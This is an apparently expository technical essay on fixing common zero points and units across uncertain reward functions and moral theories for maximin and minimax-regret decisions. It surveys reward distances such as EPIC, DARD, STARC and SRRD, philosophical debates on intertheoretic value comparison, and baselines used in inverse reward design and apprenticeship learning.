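16K‖R_A‖₂ D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ is the L2 norm of R_A, and K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. The guarantee extends to environments with different transition probabilities, because EPIC uses none. For the same reason, a large distance doesn't guarantee a large regret. If the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, all policies have the same expected return and no reward function can lead the agent astray.

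### DARD: avoiding impossible transitions

EPIC's averages include transitions between every pair of states, even if the agent could never make them. A learned reward function has seen no examples of a household robot teleporting across a room, so its score for that transition is close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the successor states from a model of the environment. Their distance, DARD, replaces the canonical reward with

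R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a possible successor of s and S″ a possible successor of s′. DARD also removes potential shaping and uses the same correlation-based distance, so it too in effect divides by a standard deviation.

They tested both distances on a simulated robot arm. Policies trained on a reward function fitted to numerical scores had an average true return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for policies trained on one fitted to comparisons between runs. Yet when the transitions came from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was smaller for the second function (0.165) than for the first (0.182). DARD ordered them correctly, with 0.050 for the first and 0.064 for the second. But DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison.

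Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound. Skalse and colleagues add that DARD's last term can still include impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ and need not be reachable from S′. In their three-state example, the agent moves in a circle whatever it does. Two reward functions that are 0 on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones have a positive DARD distance, even though neither gives the agent a reason to prefer any policy over another.

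### STARC: regret as a share of the range

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that remove both potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One of its canonicalization methods, Value-Adjusted Levelling or VAL, starts from any fixed reference policy. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under that policy. VAL replaces the reward for taking action a in state s with

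E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the random successor state. This is potential shaping with V as the potential, followed by an average over successors that removes any redistribution. The result is how much the agent gains by taking action a once and then following the reference policy, compared with following it from the start. If the robot's reference policy is to stay at the base, going to the site gets 4 − 2 + 4 = 6 under R1 and 2 − 6 + 2 = −2 under R2. Every other step gets 0.

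After canonicalization, STARC divides each reward function by its norm and measures the distance between the results. Any norm can be used, such as the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the rewards), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), or the L∞ norm (the largest absolute value). The difference in expected return between the best and worst policies, max J − min J, is also a norm here.

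Skalse and colleagues prove regret bounds in both directions. Suppose R2 ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then for every such pair,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R1, R2),

where J₁ is the expected return under R1, d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. They also prove that some pair of policies has a regret of at least another positive constant, L, times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret, as a share of the range of returns. EPIC's guarantee covered only optimal policies and had no lower bound.

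Even the upper bound doesn't hold in this form for EPIC, because EPIC doesn't remove differences due to S′-redistribution. Suppose two reward functions have tiny rewards and rank all policies in opposite orders. The same large rewards are then added to both, chosen to average to 0 over the successors of every action. These additions don't change any policy's expected return, but they dominate the correlation, so EPIC rates the two functions as almost identical.

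### How well the distances track regret

To test the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They drew pairs of random reward functions, multiplied most of them by a random factor of up to 10, and applied potential shaping to about half. Two random functions are nearly always unrelated, so they also interpolated between each pair in 16 steps to get some similar ones. This gave 49,152 comparisons. For each, they calculated the regret of following one function's optimal policy when the other was correct, divided it by the range of returns, and averaged over both directions. They then correlated this regret with 223 measures, which combined different canonicalizations, norms and distances.

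The table gives the correlations for measures that use the L2 distance in the final step.

| Norm used for rescaling | No canonicalization | EPIC | DARD | VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.146 |
| L1 | 0.352 | 0.647 | 0.453 | 0.870 |
| L2 | 0.618 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.856 |
| L∞ | 0.538 | 0.617 | 0.637 | 0.723 |

VAL does best with every norm, but the choice of norm also matters a lot. Using L1 for both the rescaling and the distance raises VAL's correlation to 0.873. The correlation for EPIC's canonicalization falls to 0.052 when the rescaling uses a version of L∞ weighted by transition probabilities and the distance uses ordinary L∞.

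These results favour rescaling for predicting regret as a share of each function's range. They can't show that the ranges are equally important, because the researchers divided regret by the range before computing any correlation, so a reward function with trivial stakes counts as much as one with enormous stakes. The researchers also didn't test max J − min J as a norm for the rescaling, although it was the range they divided regret by.

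In a larger environment, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm with continuous states. A reward function and its shaped version should have a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The shaped version was still the closest to the original, followed by a function with a second target (1.26), a random function (1.38) and the original with its sign reversed (1.71).

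### When most transitions are missing from the data

Canonicalization requires estimating average rewards, which is hard when the data cover few transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a grid of 100 squares. It has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time will experience fewer than 400 of them.

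A simulation with eight states shows how missing transitions affect EPIC. Every reward was 1 plus a random shaping term, so the canonical reward for each transition should have been the same in all 1,000 runs. With complete data, its standard deviation was 0. This rose to 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing and to 7.36 when about 77 per cent were missing. The leftover shaping was then several times larger than the underlying reward of 1.

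Their own method, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds four more averages to the formula. It takes most of its averages over transitions that follow the environment's dynamics and are therefore more likely to be in the data. If only the other transitions are missing from the data, the most shaping SRRD can leave behind is half of DARD's maximum and a third of EPIC's. Nyanhongo and colleagues then used each distance to identify which agent had produced a reward function, in seven environments with four kinds of reward function each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. They didn't include STARC, because computing its value functions can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances are meant to avoid.

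SRRD also ends by computing a correlation, so it sets the unit the same way EPIC does. That unit is a convention, and sparse data also makes it unreliable. Shaping that remains after canonicalization can inflate the norm, as in the robot example, and if two hypotheses have different gaps in their data, this may distort their units by different amounts.

### The representative sets a zero point

Each class of equivalent reward functions has many possible representatives, and choosing one sets the zero point. VAL's shaping by V subtracts the reference policy's own return, so that policy has a return of 0 under every hypothesis. Because the reference policy is available, the policy maximin selects has a worst-case return of at least 0, so it never does worse than the reference policy under any hypothesis.

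In the robot example, three procedures all remove potential shaping correctly, but maximin's choice depends on which one is used. If staying is the reference policy, staying has a value of 0 under both hypotheses and going has values of 6 and −2, so maximin selects staying. If going is the reference policy, going has a value of 0 under both hypotheses and staying has values of −6 and 2, so maximin selects going. Under EPIC's canonical rewards, staying has returns of −3 and 1 and going has returns of 3 and −1, so maximin again selects going.

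Researchers have begun to combine canonicalization with maximin, so the problem arises in practice. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) train an agent against an adversary that searches a set of plausible reward functions for the worst one. The adversary can waste its search on functions that differ only by shaping, so they group these functions together and give it one from each group. They report higher returns and faster training than with other robust methods.

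Liu, Summa and colleagues' proof that this leaves each policy's worst-case value unchanged relies on a convention that shaping adds nothing to the expected return. In one of their examples, which shows why the convention matters, an agent chooses between two actions whose rewards can each be anything from 0 to 1. With these rewards alone, every policy has a worst case of 0, so maximin is indifferent. Only the difference between the rewards, Δ, affects behaviour, and they describe two ways to represent it. If the rewards become Δ and 0, maximin selects the second action, which is sure to earn 0. If they become Δ/2 and −Δ/2, maximin selects each action with probability one half. They enforce the convention during training with an extra penalty. The convention keeps the zero points of the original reward functions, so the maximin choice is only as meaningful as those zero points were.

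### Equal norms do not mean equal stakes

Minimax regret avoids the problem of the zero point but still needs a common unit. The STARC theorems don't determine one, because they hold for every norm. Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances in a given environment agree up to constant factors. That is enough to check whether a learned reward function is approaching the true one, but not to compare regrets, where a factor of two can change the choice.

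For example, suppose one canonical reward function gives 6 on a single transition and 0 elsewhere, while another gives 2 on each of four transitions and 0 elsewhere. Their L1 norms are 6 and 8, and their L2 norms are 6 and 4. Suppose also that the agent has two policies, one better by 3 under the first reward function and the other better by 3 under the second. Dividing by the L1 norms makes the worse policy's regret 0.5 under the first function and 0.375 under the second, so minimax regret selects the policy that is better under the first. Dividing by the L2 norms makes these regrets 0.5 and 0.75, so minimax regret selects the other policy.

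Even if everyone agreed on a norm, treating a norm of 1 as the same amount of value under each hypothesis would still be a convention. In the robot example, the wrong choice has a regret of 6 under R1 and 2 under R2. After canonicalization by VAL and division by any of the L1, L2 or L∞ norms, its regret is 1 under each, so minimax regret ranks the two choices equally. If both reward functions count hours of human labour saved, the division discards a real threefold difference. The new equality is arbitrary if the original scales were.

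## Deciding whether the content of the hypotheses fixes a common scale

Dividing by a norm uses only the numbers under each hypothesis and ignores what they stand for, such as hours of labour saved or animals harmed. If the numbers under two hypotheses measure the same thing, we may be able to compare them without a further convention. Moral philosophers disagree about how often this is possible. They usually ask because they want to maximize expected value, which requires a common unit. Minimax regret requires one too, so most of their arguments also apply to it.

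### The case against comparison

The philosophers James Hudson and Edward Gracely raised the problem in 1989 and 1996 respectively. MacAskill and colleagues count them, along with Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, among the sceptics who think differences in value are never comparable across moral theories. John Broome thinks they are almost never comparable, and gives average and total utilitarianism as an example.

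The general argument for scepticism is that a theory's preferences among gambles leave its unit arbitrary. If a theory consists only of those preferences, there is no fact about how large its unit is compared with another theory's.

Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, works through the earlier example of a policy that quadruples the population and halves average happiness. If there are initially 6 billion people with average happiness x, the policy raises total happiness from 6 billion x to 12 billion x. If we use total and average happiness themselves as the two utility functions, the policy gains 6 billion x under total utilitarianism and loses x/2 under average utilitarianism. The gain is 12 billion times the loss, so expected value favours the policy unless the agent is more than 99.99999999 per cent confident in average utilitarianism. Hedden calls this crazy. Minimax regret favours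 the policy however confident the agent is, since it doesn't use probabilities.

Multiplying average happiness by a large number doesn't solve the problem. If the number is 12 billion, the two theories have equal stakes when the population grows to 24 billion, average utilitarianism prevails if it grows only to 18 billion, and total utilitarianism prevails if it grows to 30 billion. A different multiplier would move the point of equal stakes, and Hedden finds nothing in either theory that determines where it should be. Choosing 6 billion would make one person's gain in happiness today count equally under both theories, but MacAskill and colleagues object that this kind of matching depends on an arbitrary choice of population size.

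Gustafsson and Torpman avoid comparisons by having agents follow whichever theory they find most probable. Hedden tentatively suggests that what agents ought to do doesn't depend on their uncertainty about fundamental moral questions.

### Cases where the comparison seems obvious

MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard cases show only that some theories are incomparable. In other cases the comparison seems obvious. Suppose two forms of utilitarianism agree about human welfare, but only one values animals, giving an animal's life half the value of a human's. If 100 humans are worth 100 under both theories, a world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 under one and 500 under the other. Scaling both theories to the same range would reduce the value of the 100 humans from 100 to 20 under the theory that includes animals, even though the two theories agree about human welfare.

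When we say that James thinks adultery a minor wrong and Jane thinks it an abomination, a sceptic might say we mean only that it ranks higher on Jane's list of wrongs. MacAskill and colleagues answer that ranks can't explain why it seems sensible to avoid factory-farmed chicken if eating it is probably fine but might be seriously wrong, because this reasoning weighs the size of a possible wrong against its probability. They conclude that the general argument proves too much, and that its mistake is to treat a theory as nothing more than its preferences, when a theory also includes an account of why things matter.

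They also don't accept that a comparison must be wrong if it lets one theory dominate. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, this possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. Its dominance was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would matter less if Teller were right.

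This defence is less comforting for someone who uses a worst-case rule. Expected value gives less weight to improbable hypotheses, while minimax regret gives full weight to every hypothesis on the list. If some theories really have enormous stakes, which theories are on the list may determine the choice.

### Shared judgments

Jacob Ross proposed finding two options whose difference in value is the same under both theories, and using that difference as the unit. It is hard to explain what makes the difference the same. In 2009 Andrew Sepielli suggested a test that uses three options. If both theories agree on the ratio between the differences in value, we treat each difference as equal across the theories.

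Hedden shows that Sepielli's test gives contradictory results. Suppose three worlds each have one inhabitant, whose happiness is 10 in the first, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. Average and total utilitarianism agree that the difference between 10 and 4 is three times the difference between 4 and 2, so by Sepielli's test one unit of average happiness equals one unit of total happiness. If each world instead has two people at the same levels of happiness, the theories still agree on the ratio, but the difference between the first two worlds is now 6 under average utilitarianism and 12 under total utilitarianism. One unit of average happiness would then equal two units of total happiness. Sepielli later withdrew the proposal.

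Sepielli also suggested comparing theories by how much blame they attach to an act. But Hedden notes that a theory might imply that nobody deserves blame, because nobody has free will, and still treat some acts as terribly wrong.

Ross's other proposal is to infer the common scale from judgments about what to do under uncertainty. Suppose we think that someone who otherwise accepts traditional morality should choose a vegetarian meal over veal once they give Peter Singer's view of animals at least about a 1 per cent chance. Then the choice matters about 100 times as much under Singer's view as under traditional morality.

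To apply this method to the five-option example, suppose someone judges that A and B would be equally good choices if U1 and U2 were equally probable. Moving from A to B loses 30 under U1 and gains 5 under U2, so one U2 point must be worth six U1 points. After multiplying U2 by 6, the largest regrets of A to E are 60, 30, 55, 70 and 100, so minimax regret selects B.

Stefan Riedener gave the method a formal basis by proving that if our judgments about what to do under moral uncertainty satisfy certain axioms of decision theory, and each theory's preferences do too, then some choice of scales makes those judgments agree with expected value. Hedden objects that deriving the scales from these judgments is circular if we wanted the scales in order to find out what to do, and he says he has few intuitions about such cases. Riedener accepts that the scales depend on such judgments. On his constructivist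 view, a comparison between theories is the outcome of ideal deliberation about what to do, and there are no comparisons apart from facts about morally uncertain agents. This avoids positing mysterious facts about relative stakes, but it still relies on judgments that Hedden says he mostly lacks.

Worst-case rules raise a further difficulty because the judgments that fix the scales are about what to do given specified probabilities, and they must conform to expected value. An agent who adopts minimax regret because they have no probabilities can still use the resulting unit, but they need a reason to follow expected value when setting the scale and a different rule when choosing.

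### Theories that share principles

Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for common content instead. His example is Clara, who is certain that she should produce as much value as possible and that pleasure is valuable, but is unsure whether beauty is valuable too. She can measure pleasure in units called hedons, and define an aestheton as the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty has value. If p is the probability that only pleasure matters, the expected value of an option is

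hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons.

The calculation requires a hedon to have the same value under both hypotheses. Tarsney thinks this is reasonable if Clara has no doubts about pleasure itself. It would be less reasonable if, for instance, pleasure had value independently of anyone's attitudes under one hypothesis but only because people happen to want it under the other.

Tarsney calls a group of theories that can be compared in this way a *comparability class*. A class can include theories with no values in common. If one theory values only pleasure and another only knowledge, a third that values both can supply the exchange rate between them. By the same reasoning, someone's beliefs can count against a comparison. MacAskill and colleagues describe Beth, who is sure that if pleasure and accomplishment are both valuable, neither can be weighed against the other. She could reasonably conclude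 that a theory that values only pleasure is incomparable with one that values only accomplishment.

Exchange rates may also conflict. Adapting an example from MacAskill and colleagues, suppose an agent takes three theories seriously:

- T1 values a unit of pleasure and a unit of knowledge equally.
- T2 values a unit of knowledge and a unit of beauty equally.
- T3 values a unit of beauty as much as two units of pleasure.

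If knowledge has the same value under T1 and T2, and beauty has the same value under T2 and T3, then pleasure is worth half as much under T3 as under T1. Tarsney answers that the agent should hold each value constant unless they have an explanation for the change. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, because the sceptic denies that the agent needs any belief about how the theories compare.

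Sometimes shared content narrows the common scale only to a range. Suppose an agent is unsure whether to count everyone's interests equally or to give double weight to people below some threshold of wellbeing. The second view might raise the importance of the worse off, lower that of the better off, or do both. Even so, Tarsney thinks we can plausibly say that it values the interests of the worse off between one and two times as much as the first view does. A range may be enough for minimax regret, which in the five-option example selects B whenever one U2 point is worth between 3 and 11 U1 points.

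Some comparability classes have no unit. Tarsney also considers theories that absolutely forbid certain acts and share a rule that an act is forbidden if it is more likely than not to be one of those acts. An agent who is unsure which acts are absolutely forbidden can apply the rule to their moral and factual uncertainty together. But the rule doesn't assign sizes to violations, so there are no regrets to compare. Tarsney concedes that comparability classes may turn out to be small and rare.

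### Amplified theories and a universal scale

MacAskill and colleagues go further than Tarsney by arguing that two theories can imply the same preferences and still differ in how much is at stake. One theory is an *amplified* version of another if their utility functions are related by a positive affine transformation and every difference in value is greater under the first.

For example, Ursula used to think that killing is ten times as wrong as letting someone die, and now thinks they are equally wrong. She might have decided that letting die is as bad as she had thought killing was, or that killing is only as bad as she had thought letting die was. If nothing else mattered morally, the two views would rank all gambles the same way, but the stakes would be ten times as high under the first. Horror at the deaths she had failed to prevent might be fitting if she accepted the first view, but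 not if she accepted the second.

Differences like this make sense if there is a scale of value independent of any particular theory. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains that MacAskill had earlier compared value with electric charge. An object has the same charge whether we measure it in coulombs or some other unit. Similarly, an act might have an amount of value that different theories describe as larger or smaller.

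One objection is that this requires additional moral facts, which constructivism does without. It also leaves open which amplification of a theory to use. MacAskill and colleagues suggest spreading probability over many amplifications. A theory that gives priority to the worse off could in principle value a year of healthy life for someone in a rich country a million times as much as utilitarianism does, but that version seems much less plausible than one that values it about as much as utilitarianism does.

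This suggestion works for expected value but not for minimax regret, which ignores the low probability of the extreme versions. In the five-option example, suppose we add every amplification of U1 and U2 to the list of hypotheses. Every option falls short of the best under at least one of the original functions, so amplifying that function makes the option's regret as large as we like, and no option has a finite maximum regret. If we limit how far U1 and U2 can be amplified, the limits we set determine which option is chosen.

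### Uncertainty about the correct value, whatever it is

Jennifer Rose Carr tries to avoid comparing theories altogether. On her proposal, the agent is uncertain about u(a), the genuine moral value of option a, whatever that is. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* description, because it picks out the correct value function only as the correct one, without identifying it. The expected value of a is then

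Σ P(u(a) = λ) × λ,

where the sum covers every value λ that the agent thinks a might have. Since there is only one correct function, there seems to be nothing to compare. A worst-case rule could use the same set of possible values.

Aboodi (2022) objects in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison* that the agent must still justify writing all the possible values in the same unit. Suppose someone can't decide between two philosophers, each of whom has published a utility function. Calling both functions candidates for the correct one doesn't determine how to convert between their units.

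Aboodi thinks the problem is easier if the agent constructs the hypotheses from their own conflicting intuitions. In his example, Inti is deciding whether to eat a fish. She first assumes that animal suffering hardly matters. She assigns 0 to a morally neutral act and 1 to eating the fish, and on that scale avoiding it is worth −1. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Missing the meal would frustrate her just as much, so avoiding the fish is still worth −1, but eating it is now worth −6. If the two assumptions are equally probable, the expected value is −1 for avoiding the fish and −2.5 for eating it. Maximin and minimax regret also favour avoiding it.

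The same distinction applies when designing artificial agents. A designer who writes several reward functions to express their own doubts can use the same unit for all of them. If they collect the functions from different teams, they have to find out how the units compare.

### Two reference outcomes fix both levels and units

Most of these accounts supply only a common unit. Maximin also needs comparisons of levels, which MacAskill and colleagues explicitly leave aside. Clara may be sure that an extra hedon has the same value whether or not beauty matters, and still wonder whether a world without beauty would be worse if beauty matters than if it doesn't.

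An agent can fix both if there are two outcomes, H and G, that have the same value under every hypothesis, with G better than H. They don't have to be available options. We assign 0 to H and 1 to G, and convert every other value by

Vᵢ(x) = (Uᵢ(x) − Uᵢ(H)) / (Uᵢ(G) − Uᵢ(H)).

Adding a constant to Uᵢ changes neither difference, and rescaling Uᵢ multiplies both by the same factor, so Vᵢ doesn't depend on the zero point or unit originally used for Uᵢ.

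Suppose H and G have values 0 and 50 under U1, and 0 and 20 under U2. We then divide U1 by 50 and U2 by 20. If the agent instead trusts a different pair, with values 40 and 60 under U1, and 5 and 10 under U2, we subtract 40 from U1 and divide the result by 20, and subtract 5 from U2 and divide the result by 5.

| Option | U1, first pair | U2, first pair | Lowest value | U1, second pair | U2, second pair | Lowest value |
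|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C (status quo) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | **0.2** |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.4** | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

Maximin selects D with the first pair and C with the second. Minimax regret selects A with the first pair (largest regret 0.5) and B with the second (largest regret 1.5).

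If the agent knows only that the step from H to G is the same size under both hypotheses, the hypotheses have a common unit, which is enough for minimax regret but not for maximin.

The agent can use a third outcome to test whether its beliefs are consistent. With the first pair, the status quo has a value of 0.9 under U1 and 0.3 under U2. An agent who thinks that H, G and the status quo each have the same value under both hypotheses must therefore be wrong about at least one of them.

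Sepielli once suggested that a single pair of acts could set the unit of value for all moral theories, much as a metal cylinder used to define the kilogram. For example, the difference in value between listening to music and killing for fun could be defined as one unit. MacAskill and colleagues reply that theories disagree too much for this to work, because egoism and utilitarianism would differ about that pair and at least some theories will differ about any other. An agent with only a few hypotheses has a better chance of finding a suitable pair, but has to use the content of those hypotheses to justify the choice.

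### Anchors for one person's preferences

Software that recommends products already uses reference outcomes. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2007) gives the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, and calls them *anchor outcomes*. The system then asks the user questions to narrow down their utility function. For example, if the user prefers some flat to a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the best flat and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, that flat's value is at least 0.6. The system chooses its recommendation by minimax regret over the utility functions that fit the answers.

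Because every function in the set has the same anchors, a regret of 0.1 is always as bad as losing a 10 per cent chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst.

Braziunas and Boutilier found that earlier regret-based work on these models had neglected a similar problem of scale within a single utility function. People find it hard to compare outcomes that differ in more than five or six attributes, so the system asks about small groups of attributes and scores each group from 0 to 1. But the best location and the best kitchen may both score 1 without being equally important. To combine the scales, the system must also ask for the overall values of two complete outcomes for each group, one with the group at its best and one with it at its worst, with all other attributes at reference levels.

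Regan and Boutilier similarly narrow their bounds on rewards by asking whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least a number b. This question would make little sense without a scale, but they note that it can be posed as a choice between an outcome and a lottery.

These questions work because one person can compare all the outcomes and lotteries involved. The anchors also require the same outcomes to be best and worst under every candidate function. U1 and U2 don't meet this requirement, since A is the best option under U1 and the worst under U2.

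### Giving a dollar the same value

Money might provide a unit, because it is useful under most hypotheses. In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about normalizing moral theories, one reader proposes scaling every theory so that an extra dollar has the same value. The unit then depends on small changes like those in most decisions, rather than on remote possibilities such as the worst outcome the agent could bring about.

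The proposal gives strange results when a hypothesis assigns almost no value to money. Suppose an extra million dollars is worth 10 points under U1 but only 0.1 under U2. Giving the money the same value under both makes one U2 point worth 100 U1 points, and minimax regret selects E. U2 determines the choice because it assigns so little value to money. The reader who made the proposal suggests using a small share of everything the agent owns instead of a dollar, but a hypothesis could assign almost no value to that as well.

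One objection, from another comment, is that the value of one more dollar is a local property, so two nearly identical theories can receive very different weights.

The value of a dollar can also depend on what the agent has already done. Suppose a theory's value is the logarithm of the money spent on its aims. If spending falls from $100 to $50, the value of an extra dollar doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, so the theory's scaling factor must halve from 100 to 50 to keep the scaled value of a dollar at 1. The theory then has less influence and may receive even less money, until its share approaches zero. After noticing this, the reader still thought the proposal was reasonable for learning a person's values, but no longer for moral uncertainty.

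## Choosing the zero point

Value hypotheses often disagree about how good the present is. If animals matter morally, a world with factory farming is much worse than if they don't, so an agent that is unsure about animals can't treat the status quo as equally good under both views. Researchers who apply maximin to several reward functions often avoid this comparison. They choose an option or policy z as a *baseline* and count only gains and losses from it:

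Vᵢ(x) = Uᵢ(x) − Uᵢ(z).

The baseline z has a value of 0 under every hypothesis, but this doesn't imply that it is equally good under all of them. Any constant added to Uᵢ cancels, so maximin over these gains needs unit comparability but not level comparability. The method still requires a choice of z, and in some cases that choice determines which option maximin selects.

### What a baseline guarantees

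If z is available, maximin never selects an option that is worse than z under any hypothesis, as with the reference policy in the robot example. It therefore selects z unless another option is at least as good under all of them. The table applies this to the five-option example, first with the status quo C as the baseline and then with a different status quo, N, worth 20 under U1 and 3 under U2.

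| Option | U1 gain over C | U2 gain over C | Lowest | U1 gain over N | U2 gain over N | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | −6 | −6 | 80 | −3 | −3 |
| B | 25 | −1 | −1 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | **0** | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| D | −15 | 2 | −15 | 10 | 5 | **5** |
| E | −45 | 4 | −45 | −20 | 7 | −20 |

If C is set to zero under both U1 and U2, maximin picks C regardless of the units. Every other option is worse than C under one of the two, and rescaling can't turn a loss into a gain. Any of the other four options would also win if it were the baseline, because the two hypotheses rank the options in opposite orders.

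With N at zero, B, C and D are gains under both hypotheses, so maximin compares the sizes of their gains. It picks D in the original units. If we multiply U2 by 10, it picks C, whose gains are then 25 and 30. If we multiply U2 by 100, it picks B, whose gains are then 50 and 200. This zero point rules out A and E in any units, but the choice among B, C and D depends on how the units of the two utility functions compare.

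### The candidates

We can set zero at the value of a single option or policy, such as the status quo, inaction or what an expert would do. We can also base it on the whole option set, for example by using the average value of the options, which is what the agent would expect from picking at random. Other choices are the value of the worst or best option under each hypothesis. If the best option under each hypothesis is at zero, maximin becomes minimax regret.

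| Zero point | What maximin guards against | Choice in original units | Other choices if we rescale U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo or inaction (C) | Any loss from what would happen anyway | C | None |
| Default or expert policy (say, B) | Any loss from what the expert would achieve | B | None |
| Average of the five options | Doing much worse than a random pick | B | C |
| Worst option under each hypothesis | Ending up near any hypothesis's worst option | D | B, C |
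| Best option under each hypothesis | Falling far short of any hypothesis's best option | A | B, C, D, E |

With the average at zero, the agent may have no option that is guaranteed to do at least as well as a random pick. B comes closest, with a lowest value of −0.8. With the worst options at zero, an option that is last under even one hypothesis scores 0. Oddly, it then loses to any option that is never last, even if it is last by only a tiny margin and is far ahead under all the other hypotheses.

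### Why the evidence doesn't supply a zero

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated robot in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The robot's designer writes a reward function for crossing dirt and grass to reach a target, but forgets that the robot may also meet lava. The robot treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. It considers another reward function likely if behaviour that follows the written one in the training environment also scores well under the other. Training included no lava, so functions that penalize lava are as likely as functions that don't. The robot samples several functions according to these probabilities and plans for the worst case among them.

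Each sampled function is a list of weights w, and the value of a trajectory is w·φ, where φ records its features, such as how much of each terrain it crosses. Suppose we add the same constants φ₀ to the features of every trajectory. The values become

w·(φ + φ₀) = w·φ + w·φ₀.

The extra term depends on w, so it shifts each sampled function by a different amount. This doesn't affect the ranking by expected reward, but it can change the worst-case choice. For example, if we subtract the features of one action from those of every action, that action has a value of 0 under every w. If there are only two actions, the worst-case choice is then that one unless the other is better under every sampled w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly undesirable, because the zeros of a feature encoding are usually arbitrary, and say that rewards need a reference point.

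The robot can't learn the reference point from its evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that shifting the features in the training environment leaves the inferred distribution over w unchanged. People's choices between pairs of trajectories don't help either, because in the usual model the probability that someone prefers one trajectory depends only on the difference between the two rewards. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) therefore subtract the average reward of a reference behaviour before they look for the worst reward function that fits the data. They recommend using behaviour that already appears in the comparisons. In *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Kang and Oh (2025) keep such a baseline in a method practical for neural networks.

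### Three offsets compared

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three quantities to subtract from each sampled function:

- **The value of the initial state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when the sampled functions disagree widely.
- **The value of the average training features.** These are the features the robot would expect to collect by optimizing the written reward in the training environment. When in doubt, it tries to match them.
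- **The log normalizing constant.** This is cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ, taken over all trajectories ξ. It makes a trajectory's score equal to its log probability in a model where better trajectories are exponentially more likely. Loosely, it corrects for how much reward is available under wᵢ.

The log constant is a soft maximum of the options' values. If we replace the integral with a sum over the five options in the running example, the constant is 100 for U1 and about 10.15 for U2. With this offset, maximin picks A, as minimax regret does. But the offset also depends on the units. If we divided all the values by 1,000, the constant would be almost exactly the average value plus log 5, and maximin would pick B, as it does when the average is set to zero.

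The comparison was a preliminary test to find the best planner for the main experiments. It used one kind of grid map where lava was a new terrain and another where two sensors that had agreed throughout training gave conflicting readings on lava. The researchers tested each offset with the worst case taken once for the whole trajectory and with it taken separately at each step.

The average training features performed substantially better than the other two offsets. The researchers think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route much like one it would have taken in training. They expect the best offset to depend on the situation. Their result gives little reason to use training behaviour as the zero in an environment where the robot can't repeat it.

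Taking the worst case at each step, rather than over the whole trajectory, mattered even more than the offset. The researchers suggest this is because a whole-trajectory minimum works well only if one sampled function penalizes every terrain enough, while a step-by-step minimum can use a different function for each terrain. The step-by-step score may therefore not match any single sampled function.

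In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) extends the method and tries another cautious score, the average reward minus a multiple of its variance across the sampled functions. This score still needs a zero point, because adding a constant to one function changes the variance by different amounts for different options.

### An expert as the baseline

Ten years before *Inverse Reward Design*, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, used an expert's behaviour as the zero. An apprentice watches the expert without knowing the reward function, which is a weighted average of known features. If μ(ψ) lists the total discounted features that policy ψ collects and μ_E lists the expert's, the apprentice solves

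max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

The solution is no worse than the expert's policy under any allowed weights. It is strictly better under all of them if some policy beats the expert on every feature.

They tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and hit other cars 1.1 times per second. The apprentice also drove fast but hit them only 0.5 times per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road. The apprentice learned to drive at medium speed and did neither. An earlier algorithm that matches the expert's features copied both experts' faults.

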